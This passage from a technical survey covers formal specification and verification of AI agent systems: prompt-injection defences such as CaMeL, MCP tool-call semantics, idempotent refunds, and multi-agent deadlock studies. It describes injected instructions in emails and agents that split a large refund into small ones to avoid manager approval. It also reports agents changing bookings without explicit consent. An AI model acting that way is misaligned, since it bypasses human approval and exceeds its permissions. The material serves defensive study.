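This monitor is safe but soon becomes too restrictive, because *L* can only grow. Once the agent has handled orders from both Ana and Ben, it may not email either of them, even about their own refunds. The shop could start each request with a fresh conversation and an empty *L*, which would solve the problem here because requests are separate. It would also have to make sure that the agent keeps no notes between conversations, since these could carry data over without its labels.

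*Tether* (2026) applies labels to the activity of a whole computer. Its policy engine, written and verified in Lean 4, updates a security state with each action, and the engine's rules can refer to that state. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a combined label at least as strict as both. When an agent mixes public and secret data, the result therefore counts as secret.

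The agent's commands are unlabelled, so a second component called Isolate works out what each one does. Isolate runs the command in a transactional sandbox, which lets the system keep or discard all the command's effects together. It records which processes the command starts, which files they open, how data passes between them and which network calls they make. It reduces thousands of these low-level events to a short list of abstract actions, such as reading a secret file or sending data to an outside address, and the verified engine decides on those.

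This covers commands hidden inside scripts, which ordinary checks on tool calls miss. But it moves the risk to Isolate, because if Isolate misses a route by which data leaves a file, the engine will apply its rules correctly to an incorrect description. *Tether* uses Lean proofs for the engine and fuzzing for Isolate. This is sensible because a small engine with exact rules is well suited to proof, whereas the behaviour of arbitrary programs on a real operating system is very hard to prove things about.

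### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that defends against prompt injection by tracking labels on individual values inside an agent's task. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a document or message, and the language model follows them as though they came from its user. CaMeL uses two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where every value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

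In the refund shop, the program might extract the order number from a customer's email, look up the order, and refund the amount in the shop's own record. An email that ends "and also refund order 18" cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. But a dishonest customer can still give somebody else's order number, and the program will look up the wrong order without any change to its steps. The label on the number shows that it came from an email, so a policy can require that the order belong to the logged-in customer before any refund goes out, but the shop has to think of writing that policy.

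Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. The loss of seven percentage points is far smaller than in the study of customer transactions, where blocked agents rarely finished safely, but the two studies used different tasks and defences. The design is also poorly suited to some tasks. If a user writes "do whatever my manager asks for in the latest email", the model has to plan the steps without having read the email.

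CaMeL guarantees that its interpreter will enforce its policies on the flow of data, but not that the text it handles is true. An attacker who controls a document can still make its summary false, because the user asked for a summary and producing one involves no forbidden action.

### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can also do damage through a series of calls that the policy allows. Suppose the shop decides to accept partial refunds and rewrites the main condition, using a running total that the harness supplies:

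```
amount > 0
and  amount + refunded_so_far ≤ paid
and  (amount ≤ 200  or  approved)
```

Suppose a customer asks for a full refund on a 600-dollar order. The agent should request a manager's approval, but it can instead issue three 200-dollar refunds without any manager seeing them. Each refund passes the check because it is no more than 200 dollars and the total never exceeds the price of the order.

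The containment query gives little help with this mistake. When the shop compares the new policy with the old one, the solver can return a second refund of 200 dollars on an order that has already had one. That is a correct counterexample, and it is also exactly what the shop wanted to start allowing, so a reviewer would probably accept the change. The fault appears only when somebody looks at the whole series of calls and asks how much money can leave without approval. A search over possible orders of calls, like the one Dickson attributes to Greenlight, could find the three-step run if the shop had stated the right property. The repair is to apply the threshold to the total:

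```
amount + refunded_so_far ≤ 200  or  approved
```

Even under the repaired policy, manipulated agents could still refund one order after another. At 300 requests an hour and up to 200 dollars each, the shop could lose up to 60,000 dollars an hour. The shop can limit the loss with another rule, such as a cap of 5,000 dollars a day on refunds that no person has approved. Software can enforce that cap whatever the agents do, but on a busy day it will also delay refunds that customers are owed, so somebody has to choose the figure.

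A refund cap does not specify which customers deserve a refund. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a refund limit precisely enough for software to apply, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Security, legal and finance staff may also disagree about the rules before anyone writes them down. Dickson adds that many of a company's policies are kept in old folders or known only to a few long-serving employees.

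## Specifying how agents call tools

A policy specifies whether an agent may refund an order, but not what should happen if the refund tool pays the customer and the reply never reaches the agent. That depends on the tool and on the messages that carry the call. Many agents exchange those messages under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client within the harness sends requests to a server, a program that offers tools, and the server answers them.

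### What the protocol fixes

A client can ask a server for its tools and receives a definition of each one. The definition of the shop's refund tool might look like this, in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order":  { "type": "string" },
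      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The input schema is a small formal specification. Any program can check that the order is text and the amount is a number above zero, so a refund of minus 50 dollars fails before anyone checks the refund policy. The schema cannot compare the amount with what the customer paid, because that figure is in the shop's database. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, a definition may also include a schema for the tool's output, which the server's structured results must then match.

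A tool's description is ordinary English for the language model to read. For example, the description "Refund a customer for an order" leaves open whether calling the tool twice refunds the customer twice, and whether the tool also emails the customer. Developers can attach hints about a tool's behaviour, including one that marks the tool as safe to call more than once. A hint is only the developer's claim, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server.

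A full specification of a tool call therefore has three layers:

| Layer | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a message | The amount is a number above zero | A schema |
| Order of messages | Every reply answers an earlier request | A state machine |
| What the tool does | The customer gets the money once | Usually no check, because only an English description exists |

MCP provides a schema for its messages. It gives the rules for message order in prose, using capitalised words such as MUST and SHOULD to separate requirements from recommendations. Each tool's developer decides what the tool does.

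### One call under the July 2026 revision

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names its revisions by date. The current one, 2026-07-28, replaced 2025-11-25. Suppose a language model outputs a call to refund 80 dollars on order 17. The client sends the server a message containing the protocol version, the method `tools/call`, the tool's name, the two arguments and a request identifier. Over HTTP, the client also copies the version, method and tool name into the message's headers, so that a gateway can route the call without reading the body. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page requires the server to reject a call whose headers and body don't match.

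The server checks the arguments, runs the tool and sends a reply with the same identifier. The reply may contain a finished result or an error. If the tool does not exist or the message is malformed, the client may keep the error from the language model, which can rarely fix such problems. If the tool itself reports a failure, such as an amount out of range, the client should pass the error on so the model can correct the call and try again.

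The server can also reply that it needs more input, which would suit refunds above 200 dollars. It returns a form asking for approval, and the client collects the answer and sends the whole call again with a new identifier. The server does not have to store anything, because it can put what it needs into a string that the client sends back unchanged. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) page tells servers to treat this string as if an attacker controlled it. It recommends tying the string to the caller, a short time limit and the main details of the original call. With that protection, nobody can reuse approval for a 250-dollar refund to get a 300-dollar one. The same approval might still work twice for 250 dollars unless the server itself prevents this.

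Under the previous revision, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and a set of features, and later messages could belong to a session. The July revision removed the handshake and sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change, sessions had tied each client to the machine that held its state, which made it hard to spread the load across machines.

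The change also makes the order of messages easier to model, since any request can now come first. But some of the difficulty has moved into the tools. A tool that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier for it, and the language model has to copy that identifier into later calls.

The most important change for refunds is that a lost connection now cancels the request, and the client cannot recover the reply. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page instructs clients to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. Previously, servers were not supposed to treat a lost connection as a cancellation, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) let them offer clients a way to reconnect and collect what they had missed.

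### A refund paid twice

Clients should also set a time limit on every request and cancel it when the time runs out. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) page warns that a cancellation can arrive after the server has finished the work. If the request was for a refund, the customer already has the money even though the harness's call timed out. If the harness marks an order as refunded only when it receives the tool's reply, the order is still unmarked, so the policy "not refunded" allows a second call.

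The harness moves between three states:

```
             Send                 Receive
   ready ------------> waiting ------------> done
     ^                    |
     |      Time out      |
     +--------------------+
```

A model of one order also has to include the requests and the payments:

```
State:      harness: ready, waiting or done
            n: the number of the latest request
            queue: requests the tool has not handled yet
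            handled: requests the tool has handled
            payouts: how many refunds the tool has paid
Start:      harness = ready, n = 0, queue and handled are empty, payouts = 0
Send:       if harness = ready, n goes up by 1, n joins queue
            and harness becomes waiting
Pay:        if request r is in queue, r moves to handled
            and payouts goes up by 1
Receive:    if harness = waiting and n is in handled, harness becomes done
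Time out:   if harness = waiting, harness becomes ready
Invariant:  payouts ≤ 1
```

A request that gets lost, or that the server cancels in time, simply stays in the queue. The invariant is the shop's rule of at most one refund per order. A model checker would find that five steps can break it:

| Step | Harness | Latest request | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ready | none | 0 |
| 1. Send | waiting | 1 | 0 |
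| 2. Pay | waiting | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Time out | ready | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Send | waiting | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Pay | waiting | 2 | 2 |

No shorter run breaks the invariant, because two payouts need two requests and the harness can send a second request only after a timeout. The same five steps can also cause a double payment in other orders, for example if the harness sends both requests before the tool pays either.

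MCP's request identifiers do not show whether a request is a retry, because a retry gets a new identifier. If the server receives requests 7 and 8 with the same arguments, it cannot distinguish a retry from a deliberate second refund. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

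The shop could forbid retries. That would satisfy the invariant, but if the original request never reached the tool, the customer would get nothing. A better repair is for the harness to create a key for the refund before the first attempt and send the same key with every retry. The tool keeps a set called `seen`, which starts empty and holds the keys it has already acted on. Two new steps replace Pay:

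```
Pay once:   if request r is in queue and its key is not in seen,
            r moves to handled, payouts goes up by 1 and the key joins seen
Replay:     if request r is in queue and its key is in seen,
            r moves to handled, and the tool returns the stored result
```

The repair prevents a second payout, however many retries there are. At the start, `payouts` is 0 and the key is not in `seen`. Only "Pay once" changes either value, and it can happen only while both of these hold. It sets `payouts` to 1 and adds the key to `seen`. After that, only "Replay" can handle a request, so `payouts` never exceeds 1.

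The argument assumes that the tool pays and stores the key in a single step. If the tool crashes after paying but before storing the key, the next retry pays again. In slides for an MCP developer summit in India, Munjal applies the same fix to a refund tool and advises developers to save the key and the effect in one database transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. But a transaction in the shop's database cannot include a payment made by an outside company, so the tool must also pass the key to the payment service, which must store it too.

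The argument also assumes that every request for the order has the same key. The harness can easily reuse the key when it retries by itself. But if the language model receives a timeout error and requests the refund again, the harness may create a new key. The shop's other agent may also create a new key if it picks up the same request. The tool would then pay twice. The key protects only against repeated messages, so the tool also needs to check whether the order has already been refunded.

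A designer also has to decide what happens when a key is reused with different contents, and how long to keep each key. A published library, the Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency*, stores each response under the caller's identity and key, together with a fingerprint of the original request. If the same key arrives with different contents, the server reports a conflict instead of replaying the old response. Each stored response also expires. A retry after that would look like a new request, so the shop would have to keep its keys for longer than any retry could take to arrive.

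### A precondition and a postcondition

A precondition states what must be true before an operation runs, and a postcondition states what the operation then guarantees. They can replace the vague sentence in the tool's definition. In the version below, `refunded(o)` is the amount the shop has refunded on order *o*, and a prime mark means the value after the call.

```
issue_refund(order, amount, key)

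Precondition:
  order is in the shop's records
  0 < amount ≤ paid(order)
  refunded(order) = 0
  amount ≤ 200  or  approved(order, amount)
  key is not in the store

Postcondition:
  refunded'(order) = amount
  refunded'(o) = refunded(o)   for every other order o
  store'(key) = (order, amount, "refunded")
  the result is "refunded"
```

In Hoare's classic method for proving programs, the caller has to make sure that the precondition holds, and the operation may do anything if it does not. That is too risky here because a language model chooses the order and the amount. The tool has to check the precondition and behave predictably when it fails, so the specification needs two more cases:

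```
If store(key) has the same order and amount:
  nothing changes, and the result is the stored one

In every other case:
  nothing changes, and the result is a refusal with the reason
```

All three of the shop's rules follow. Only the first case changes `refunded`, and it requires that the amount be no larger than what the customer paid and that refunds above 200 dollars have an approval. It also requires `refunded(order)` to be 0 and leaves it above 0, so it can happen only once per order, whatever keys the agents use. The tool must finish one call on an order before it starts the next, because otherwise two calls could both read 0 and both issue a refund.

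After a timeout, the harness can also conclude from the specification that the refund either happened in full or not at all, and that sending the same key again is safe in both cases. The line about other orders adds a guarantee that schemas and English descriptions usually lack, though it looks trivial.

MCP definitions have no field for such a contract. The developer can put a short version in the description, so that the language model knows what to expect, but must write the checks that enforce it in the tool's code. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) define tool integrity, which requires a tool's definition at each call to be identical to the one the user approved. They prove that software can check this by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing it before each call. Like a runtime monitor, the check works on one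 run at a time. It cannot detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same, which Acharya and Gupta list as an open problem.

Acharya and Gupta model MCP as a labelled transition system, a state machine in which every step has a name, such as "call a tool" or "read a resource". Each state records the open connections, the information available to each agent and the permissions it holds. Tool integrity is one of the framework's four properties. The others govern where confidential data may go, how much authority an agent can gather, and whether information from one server may enter a call to another. Acharya and Gupta prove that the limit on confidential data can be checked when the numbers of trust zones and secrecy levels are finite.

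The paper also sorts 23 kinds of attack into seven categories and compares 12 existing defences, none of which covers more than 34% of the attacks. Its own design combines four layers of protection meant to cover 21 of the 23 (91%), but nobody has built it, so that figure is untested. The definitions are more useful than the percentages because a developer can adopt tool integrity without the rest of the design.

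### Checking the protocols themselves

A correct refund tool may share an agent with many other tools, and the agent may use several protocols. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such combinations, covering MCP and four other protocols, including Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate work to each other. Its system, AgentThread, extracts the requirements from each protocol's documents and links each to its source. Software drafts much of this and people check it. A program then translates the result into TLA+, and a model checker looks for runs of up to 12 operations that break a security property. For MCP, the model has 37 requirements, 11 kinds of step and seven main properties. If a requirement is ambiguous, the model allows every reading of it.

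The team applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. Where possible, the team replayed the counterexamples on the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Its 80 tests confirmed 12 of the 35 failures in real code.

Most of the 35 failures do not violate a protocol's own rules, because many of the properties come from the researchers' list of what a secure protocol should guarantee. A2A, for instance, does not limit how far an agent may pass on authority it has received, so a failed check on that property points to a missing requirement. The MCP library that the team tested, however, clearly violated the protocol's requirement that servers sanitise tool output.

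The team then modelled eight combinations of protocols, including MCP with itself, and found that 30 of the 43 security requirements they checked across protocol boundaries failed. In a typical case, text that an agent reads through one server influences what it does through another. Each message is valid and each server works as intended, but no protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing the combined effect. The failures show that checking each protocol separately is not enough, but they do not show how often real systems are vulnerable, because the models were small and the researchers chose the requirements.

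In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) stated eight invariants for the software that carries out tool calls and checked them with tests instead of a model checker. For example, a tool's description can never grant permission, and an approval works only once. Liu built two quite different implementations and ran both on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. Both stopped every attack and completed every task. All 18 attacks succeeded when there were no such checks, and 11 succeeded against more ordinary safeguards.

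The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Liu designed the attacks around known properties and wrote both implementations to satisfy the same invariants. Removing the checks from one implementation, one at a time, is more informative. In seven of the 16 reduced versions, no additional attack succeeded. Separate tests aimed at the missing check detected its absence in six of these seven, and the other lacked only its audit log. An implementation could therefore get a full score on the 18 attacks with a check missing.

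Liu also tested the implementations with live language models on tasks from AgentDojo, the test set that Debenedetti and colleagues used for CaMeL. The implementations blocked all ten calls that a DeepSeek model made in pursuit of an attacker's goal, while GPT-6.1 Sol made no such calls. In a later round without attacks, three other models completed 68 of 69 tasks when unrestricted, 60 of 68 under one implementation, and 59 of 67 under the other. The permissions allowed only the exact changes in a reference solution, which is stricter than most companies would want.

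Liu's software marks each single-use approval as used before it acts, but this guarantees single use only within one running process, not across several machines or after a crash. A shop that copied this design for its refund keys could pay the same refund twice after a restart, so it should keep the keys in permanent storage.

### A standard that changes every few months

MCP has had five dated revisions in less than 21 months, from November 2024 to July 2026. Older network protocols changed much more slowly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues cite formal work on several of them, including TCP, whose main specification was in force from 1981 to 2022. Researchers published a rigorous version of it with conformance tests in 2005. They could spend years on such a model and still finish in time for it to be useful. But even stable protocols were not always verified early. The cited analysis of WPA2,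 a Wi-Fi security standard, appeared in 2020, about 16 years after the standard and three years after researchers had found a serious flaw in it.

Models of MCP have gone out of date within months. Acharya and Gupta's model includes the opening handshake, which no longer exists. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues modelled the November 2025 revision. In one of their counterexamples, a session closes but the credential it used stays valid. The concern about credentials may remain, but somebody would have to restate the property without sessions and check it again. Liu's tests, published in November 2026, cover both the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. Some features have lasted for only one revision, such as a notification about completed requests for user input, which was added in November 2025 and removed in July 2026.

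Some changes should make the work easier. With the July revision, MCP adopted a rule requiring at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This gives anyone maintaining a model a year's notice of removals, though not of additions. AgentThread's links also help, because maintainers can follow them from a changed sentence in the standard to the parts of the model that depend on it. Once people have accepted the extracted requirements, the translation and model checking run automatically, but people still have to collect the documents and write the code that connects the model to each library.

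Unclear prose will remain a problem. In their proposal to remove sessions from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the maintainers admitted that the existing text was "imprecise about which behaviors are session-bound". Where the text allows two readings, an outsider can only model both, whereas the maintainers could decide which one they meant. A formal model would probably keep up with the protocol best if the maintainers updated it with each revision.

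The refund shop can model the double payment without modeling the whole protocol. It needs three facts: replies can go missing, the harness may retry, and a retry has a new identifier. The old option to reconnect could have made lost replies rarer, but servers did not have to offer it, so the same counterexample applied before July. The contract for `issue_refund` does not mention MCP, so the shop could keep it if it moved to a different protocol.

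## Specifying how several agents coordinate

The contract for `issue_refund` requires the tool to finish one call on an order before it starts the next. When several agents work in parallel, how they wait for each other must also be specified, and waiting agents can get stuck. Amazon's engineers adopted TLA+ for problems like this, where an error appears only when separate machines happen to act in a particular order.

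The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose two agents take four steps each. Choosing which four of the eight positions belong to one agent fixes the whole order, so there are 8! ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70 possible orders. With three agents there are 12! ÷ (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650. A hundred test runs would cover very few of these and would probably keep repeating the same ones.

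Many orders pass through the same states, so a model checker does not have to try each order separately. If only each agent's progress matters, two agents have 5 × 5 = 25 combined positions and three have 125. Shared data and messages multiply these numbers. In *S-Bus* (2026), which deals with agents that edit shared text, the checker covered all 20.8 million states of a three-agent model, but the four-agent model had to be reduced.

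### Correct agents, wrong result

Agents can each do their job properly and still produce a bad result together. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. A faulty update had left several services on a bad version. A maintenance agent had to find and repair them, while a release agent had to make a trial copy of one service. The maintenance agent listed the services before the copy existed, so the copy was not on its list. The release agent then read the bad version and built its copy from it, about two seconds before the repairs. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and would have served real users at the next release.

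If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a parallel run as correct only if running the agents one at a time, in some order, could have given the same result. Databases have long used this definition under the name serialisability. On ten tasks that involved conflicts, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials.

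Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor communication happen because agents act on outdated information. An agent thinks for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, and other agents can change the original several times during that period. Tools usually finish in milliseconds, so most of the danger comes from the thinking time.

### Two workers and two locks

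An obvious remedy is a lock, which only one worker can hold at a time. The refund shop needs two locks. One on the order record keeps the two workers from both refunding the same order, and one on the payment ledger protects the running total that the shop compares with its daily cap. Suppose worker A takes a new refund request, so it locks the order first and then the ledger. Worker B takes a complaint that the refund for the same order never arrived, so it locks the ledger first and then the order.

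```
State:      who holds the order lock and the ledger lock (A, B or nobody)
            the next line of each worker
Start:      nobody holds a lock, and both workers are at line 1

            Worker A                     Worker B
Line 1      lock the order               lock the ledger
Line 2      lock the ledger              lock the order
Line 3      refund if not yet refunded   refund if not yet refunded
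Line 4      release both locks           release both locks

Step:       either worker carries out its next line, but it can take
            a lock only while nobody holds it
Property:   until both workers have finished, at least one can take a step
```

Two steps are enough to break the property:

| Step | Order lock | Ledger lock | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | nobody | line 1 | line 1 |
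| 1. A locks the order | A | nobody | line 2 | line 1 |
| 2. B locks the ledger | A | B | line 2 | line 2 |

A now waits for the ledger, B waits for the order, and neither releases what it holds, so they are deadlocked. No customer can get a refund, because every refund needs the ledger.

The locks allow only two of the 70 possible orders to finish, one in which A completes all its steps before B starts and one in which B completes all its steps before A starts. Every other attempt deadlocks after two steps. A tester who starts the workers a minute apart may see only the successful runs. The longer a worker takes between lines 1 and 2, the more likely the deadlock is.

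If worker B also locks the order first, the workers can't deadlock. The worker that gets the order lock finishes before the other can start, and a checker finds no deadlock in any of the model's 16 reachable states.

The same repair works for any number of workers and locks. The designer numbers the locks and lets a worker request only a lock with a higher number than any it already holds. In a deadlock like this one, the workers form a circle in which each waits for a lock that the next one holds. Under the rule, each lock in the circle would need a higher number than the one before it, so the first lock would need a higher number than itself, which is impossible.

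The model leaves out crashes. A worker that stops permanently while holding the ledger lock blocks all the other workers, whatever the locking order. A checker would report this if the designer added a step in which a worker crashes.

Databases often let deadlocks happen, then cancel one of the transactions and undo its changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that this may fail with agents, because their actions take effect outside the database. Cancelling would be safe in the shop's model, since no worker pays before it holds both locks. If a worker paid after taking only one lock, cancelling it would not bring the money back. Agents may also hold locks for minutes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a standard database locking method caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4% faster than running the agents one at a time.

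As an alternative, *CoAgent* proposes letting agents work without locks and notifying each one when another changes something it has read. The agent's language model then judges whether the change affects its plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with almost the same share of correct results. But the guarantee depends on the language model's judgement, and in 5% of trials a cheap DeepSeek model misjudged whether a notification mattered. For payments, the shop should put both locks inside the refund tool, whose code always takes them in the same order and holds them only while it runs.

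### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

Some tasks need longer exchanges that do not fit inside one tool. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model draft the protocol for such tasks and use a model checker to correct it. The process has four stages:

1. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reads a prose description of the task. It lists the participants, the shared resources and the message channels, including which kinds of message each channel may carry.
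2. The agent writes each participant's steps in PlusCal. Where a participant will have to make a decision, the text gives the options as "either … or".
3. A program translates the PlusCal into TLA+, and the model checker TLC tries every order of steps and every option. To keep the search finite, the model normally limits each channel to three waiting messages.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the agent receives the counterexample and revises the steps. The list of participants, resources and channels stays the same.

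One of the hard tasks was to write a long survey paper with seven agents, six locks and 17 channels. TLC returned a 97-step trace that ended in deadlock. The data analyst had answered one request from each researcher and stopped. The reviewer then sent a section back for revision, and its researcher asked the analyst for new figures. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. The agent changed the protocol so that the analyst keeps working until every researcher has finished, and then fixed a similar fault in the reviewer's steps. TLC searched the 7.7 million states of the final version and found no violation.

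Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks. The first draft passed in 30 of them (62.5%), including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only four of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs. TLC checked each final protocol in less than a minute, and the whole process cost about $4 and took ten minutes per task.

Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed without repair, because the drafting model already took locks in a fixed order. It would probably have avoided the shop's deadlock too. Tasks with messages were harder. In six cases a central agent stopped too early, as the analyst did. In seven others, an agent waited only for one message when a different one might arrive, such as waiting for an approval when the reviewer had sent a rejection. A real agent might read whichever message came, so some of these repairs may have improved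 the description more than the system.

Another five attempts came after searches ran out of time. The agent then sometimes simplified the protocol by removing retries or choices, and a proof about the simplified version covers less of the original task.

### Why TraceFix does not check liveness

TLC checked four main safety properties: no two agents hold the same lock, the agents never deadlock, no agent finishes while holding a lock, and no messages remain unread at the end. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because agent protocols often contain loops that may legitimately run forever. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a paper, and requiring every run to end would rule out a protocol that correctly allows this.

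That is a good reason not to require every run to end, but a weaker liveness property would avoid the problem. "Every submission eventually gets a verdict" allows endless rejections and still rules out a reviewer who never replies. The refund shop's liveness property, that every request eventually gets an answer, has the same form.

Freedom from deadlock does not guarantee that every customer is eventually served. TLC reports a deadlock only when no part of the model can take a step. If two refund workers blocked each other over a pair of order records while a third kept serving other customers forever, TLC would report no deadlock, even though two customers would wait indefinitely.

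### Results with and without checking

Xia and colleagues also ran the agents in simulated versions of the tasks, using the small models gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano. For 15 tasks, they compared a protocol that had passed the check with one that had failed it, under otherwise identical conditions. Runs ended in deadlock or livelock (endless activity without progress) 14.1% of the time with the passing protocol and 31.1% with the failing one. Average completion of the task's objectives was 82.1% and 72.6%, respectively. The difference was largest when the simulation made tools fail, because failures cause retries, which designers tend to overlook.

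A larger comparison covered all 48 tasks and four ways of running the agents. These are the results for gpt-5-mini:

| Arrangement | Runs meeting every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, plus a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room, with no protocol or locks | 29.3% | 32.6% |

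The chat room result provides little evidence about checking, because those agents had no locks. The 15-task comparison is better evidence, although the same team designed the tasks and the method. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but often left tasks unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

### Dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a much simpler test to examine how much the protocol matters. In Dijkstra's Dining Philosophers problem, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. In the benchmark, a language model plays each philosopher and decides at every turn whether to take a fork, put its forks down or wait.

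When five philosophers had to act at the same moment and could not talk, all five language models often deadlocked. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, while players who chose at random deadlocked in only 13%. Copies of one model with the same view of the table tend to make the same choice, which causes the deadlock.

The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions:

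| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

The instruction about forks was for even-numbered philosophers to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they could not all hold one fork while waiting for a neighbor's. This rule closely resembles the shop's fixed locking order and adds only a paragraph to the prompt. Three rounds of messages also prevented deadlock but needed four to five times as many calls to the language model. A single round was probably too short for the philosophers to settle who would go first. Even after three rounds, they did what they had announced only 76% of the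 time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their results when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides the outcome. Under the same original rules, the rate ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, and they tried the new instructions and extra rounds of messages on only one model. Those conditions had 20 runs each, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Letting philosophers act one at a time eliminated deadlock for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mostly by waiting until time ran out. However, changing the protocol took one model from nearly constant failure to none, a larger difference than any between models.

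### What share of failures a coordination model could catch

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. A language model assigned most of the labels, so each type's share of the failures is approximate.

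A coordination model is most likely to help with failures in which agents stop too early or do not recognise when to stop, which together make up a little under a fifth of the total. A checker can catch these when the fault is in the protocol, as with the data analyst who left before the revisions, but not when an agent mistakes unfinished work for finished work. Needless repetition of steps accounts for roughly another sixth. A protocol can forbid some repeats, though many probably happen within a single agent's work. A coordination model cannot catch most of the remaining types, such as when an agent ignores the task's requirements, acts against its own reasoning or checks a result badly.

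A reasonable estimate is therefore 10% to 20% of the failures, and at most about a third. This is a judgement based on the definitions of the failure types, because nobody has modelled the failed systems and counted. Yang and colleagues are more optimistic and attribute the whole category of "inter-agent misalignment", which they put at 36.9%, to concurrency. But this category includes agents that fail to ask for clarification, which no lock or message order would fix.

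The share also depends on how the agents work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of the failure types they found disappear and others appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. Yang and colleagues cite the Silo-Bench benchmark, in which 67% of failures came from agents submitting answers too early or failing to reach agreement. A coordination model would probably help more in such systems.

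### Making agents keep to the protocol

A checked protocol helps only if the agents follow it. In *TraceFix*, the agents learn the order of steps from their prompts. The monitor rejects undeclared locks, channels and message types, but it does not check the order. It would let refund worker B lock the ledger first, because B is allowed to use both locks. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor to agents departing from the order. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), a system from Cisco, likewise blocks undeclared tools and delegations.

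Enforcement matters more with weaker agents. When Xia and colleagues replaced gpt-5-mini with gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. Enforcement probably explains most of this difference. Xia and colleagues credit the checked protocol, but the agents that were given only prompts had that protocol too.

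To enforce the order, the harness has to record where each agent is in the protocol and refuse any step not allowed there. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does this for single agents by offering the language model only the tools allowed at that point. In one example, a refund agent cannot propose a refund until it has verified the customer's identity, and only a person can approve the refund.

Sikaroudi tested the idea on airline tasks in which the agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first replied, "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." An ordinary agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and one running gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks. The restricted agent never did. With Haiku, the restricted agent completed 105 runs and the ordinary agent completed 112. With gpt-4.1, they completed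 22 and 20 tasks, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

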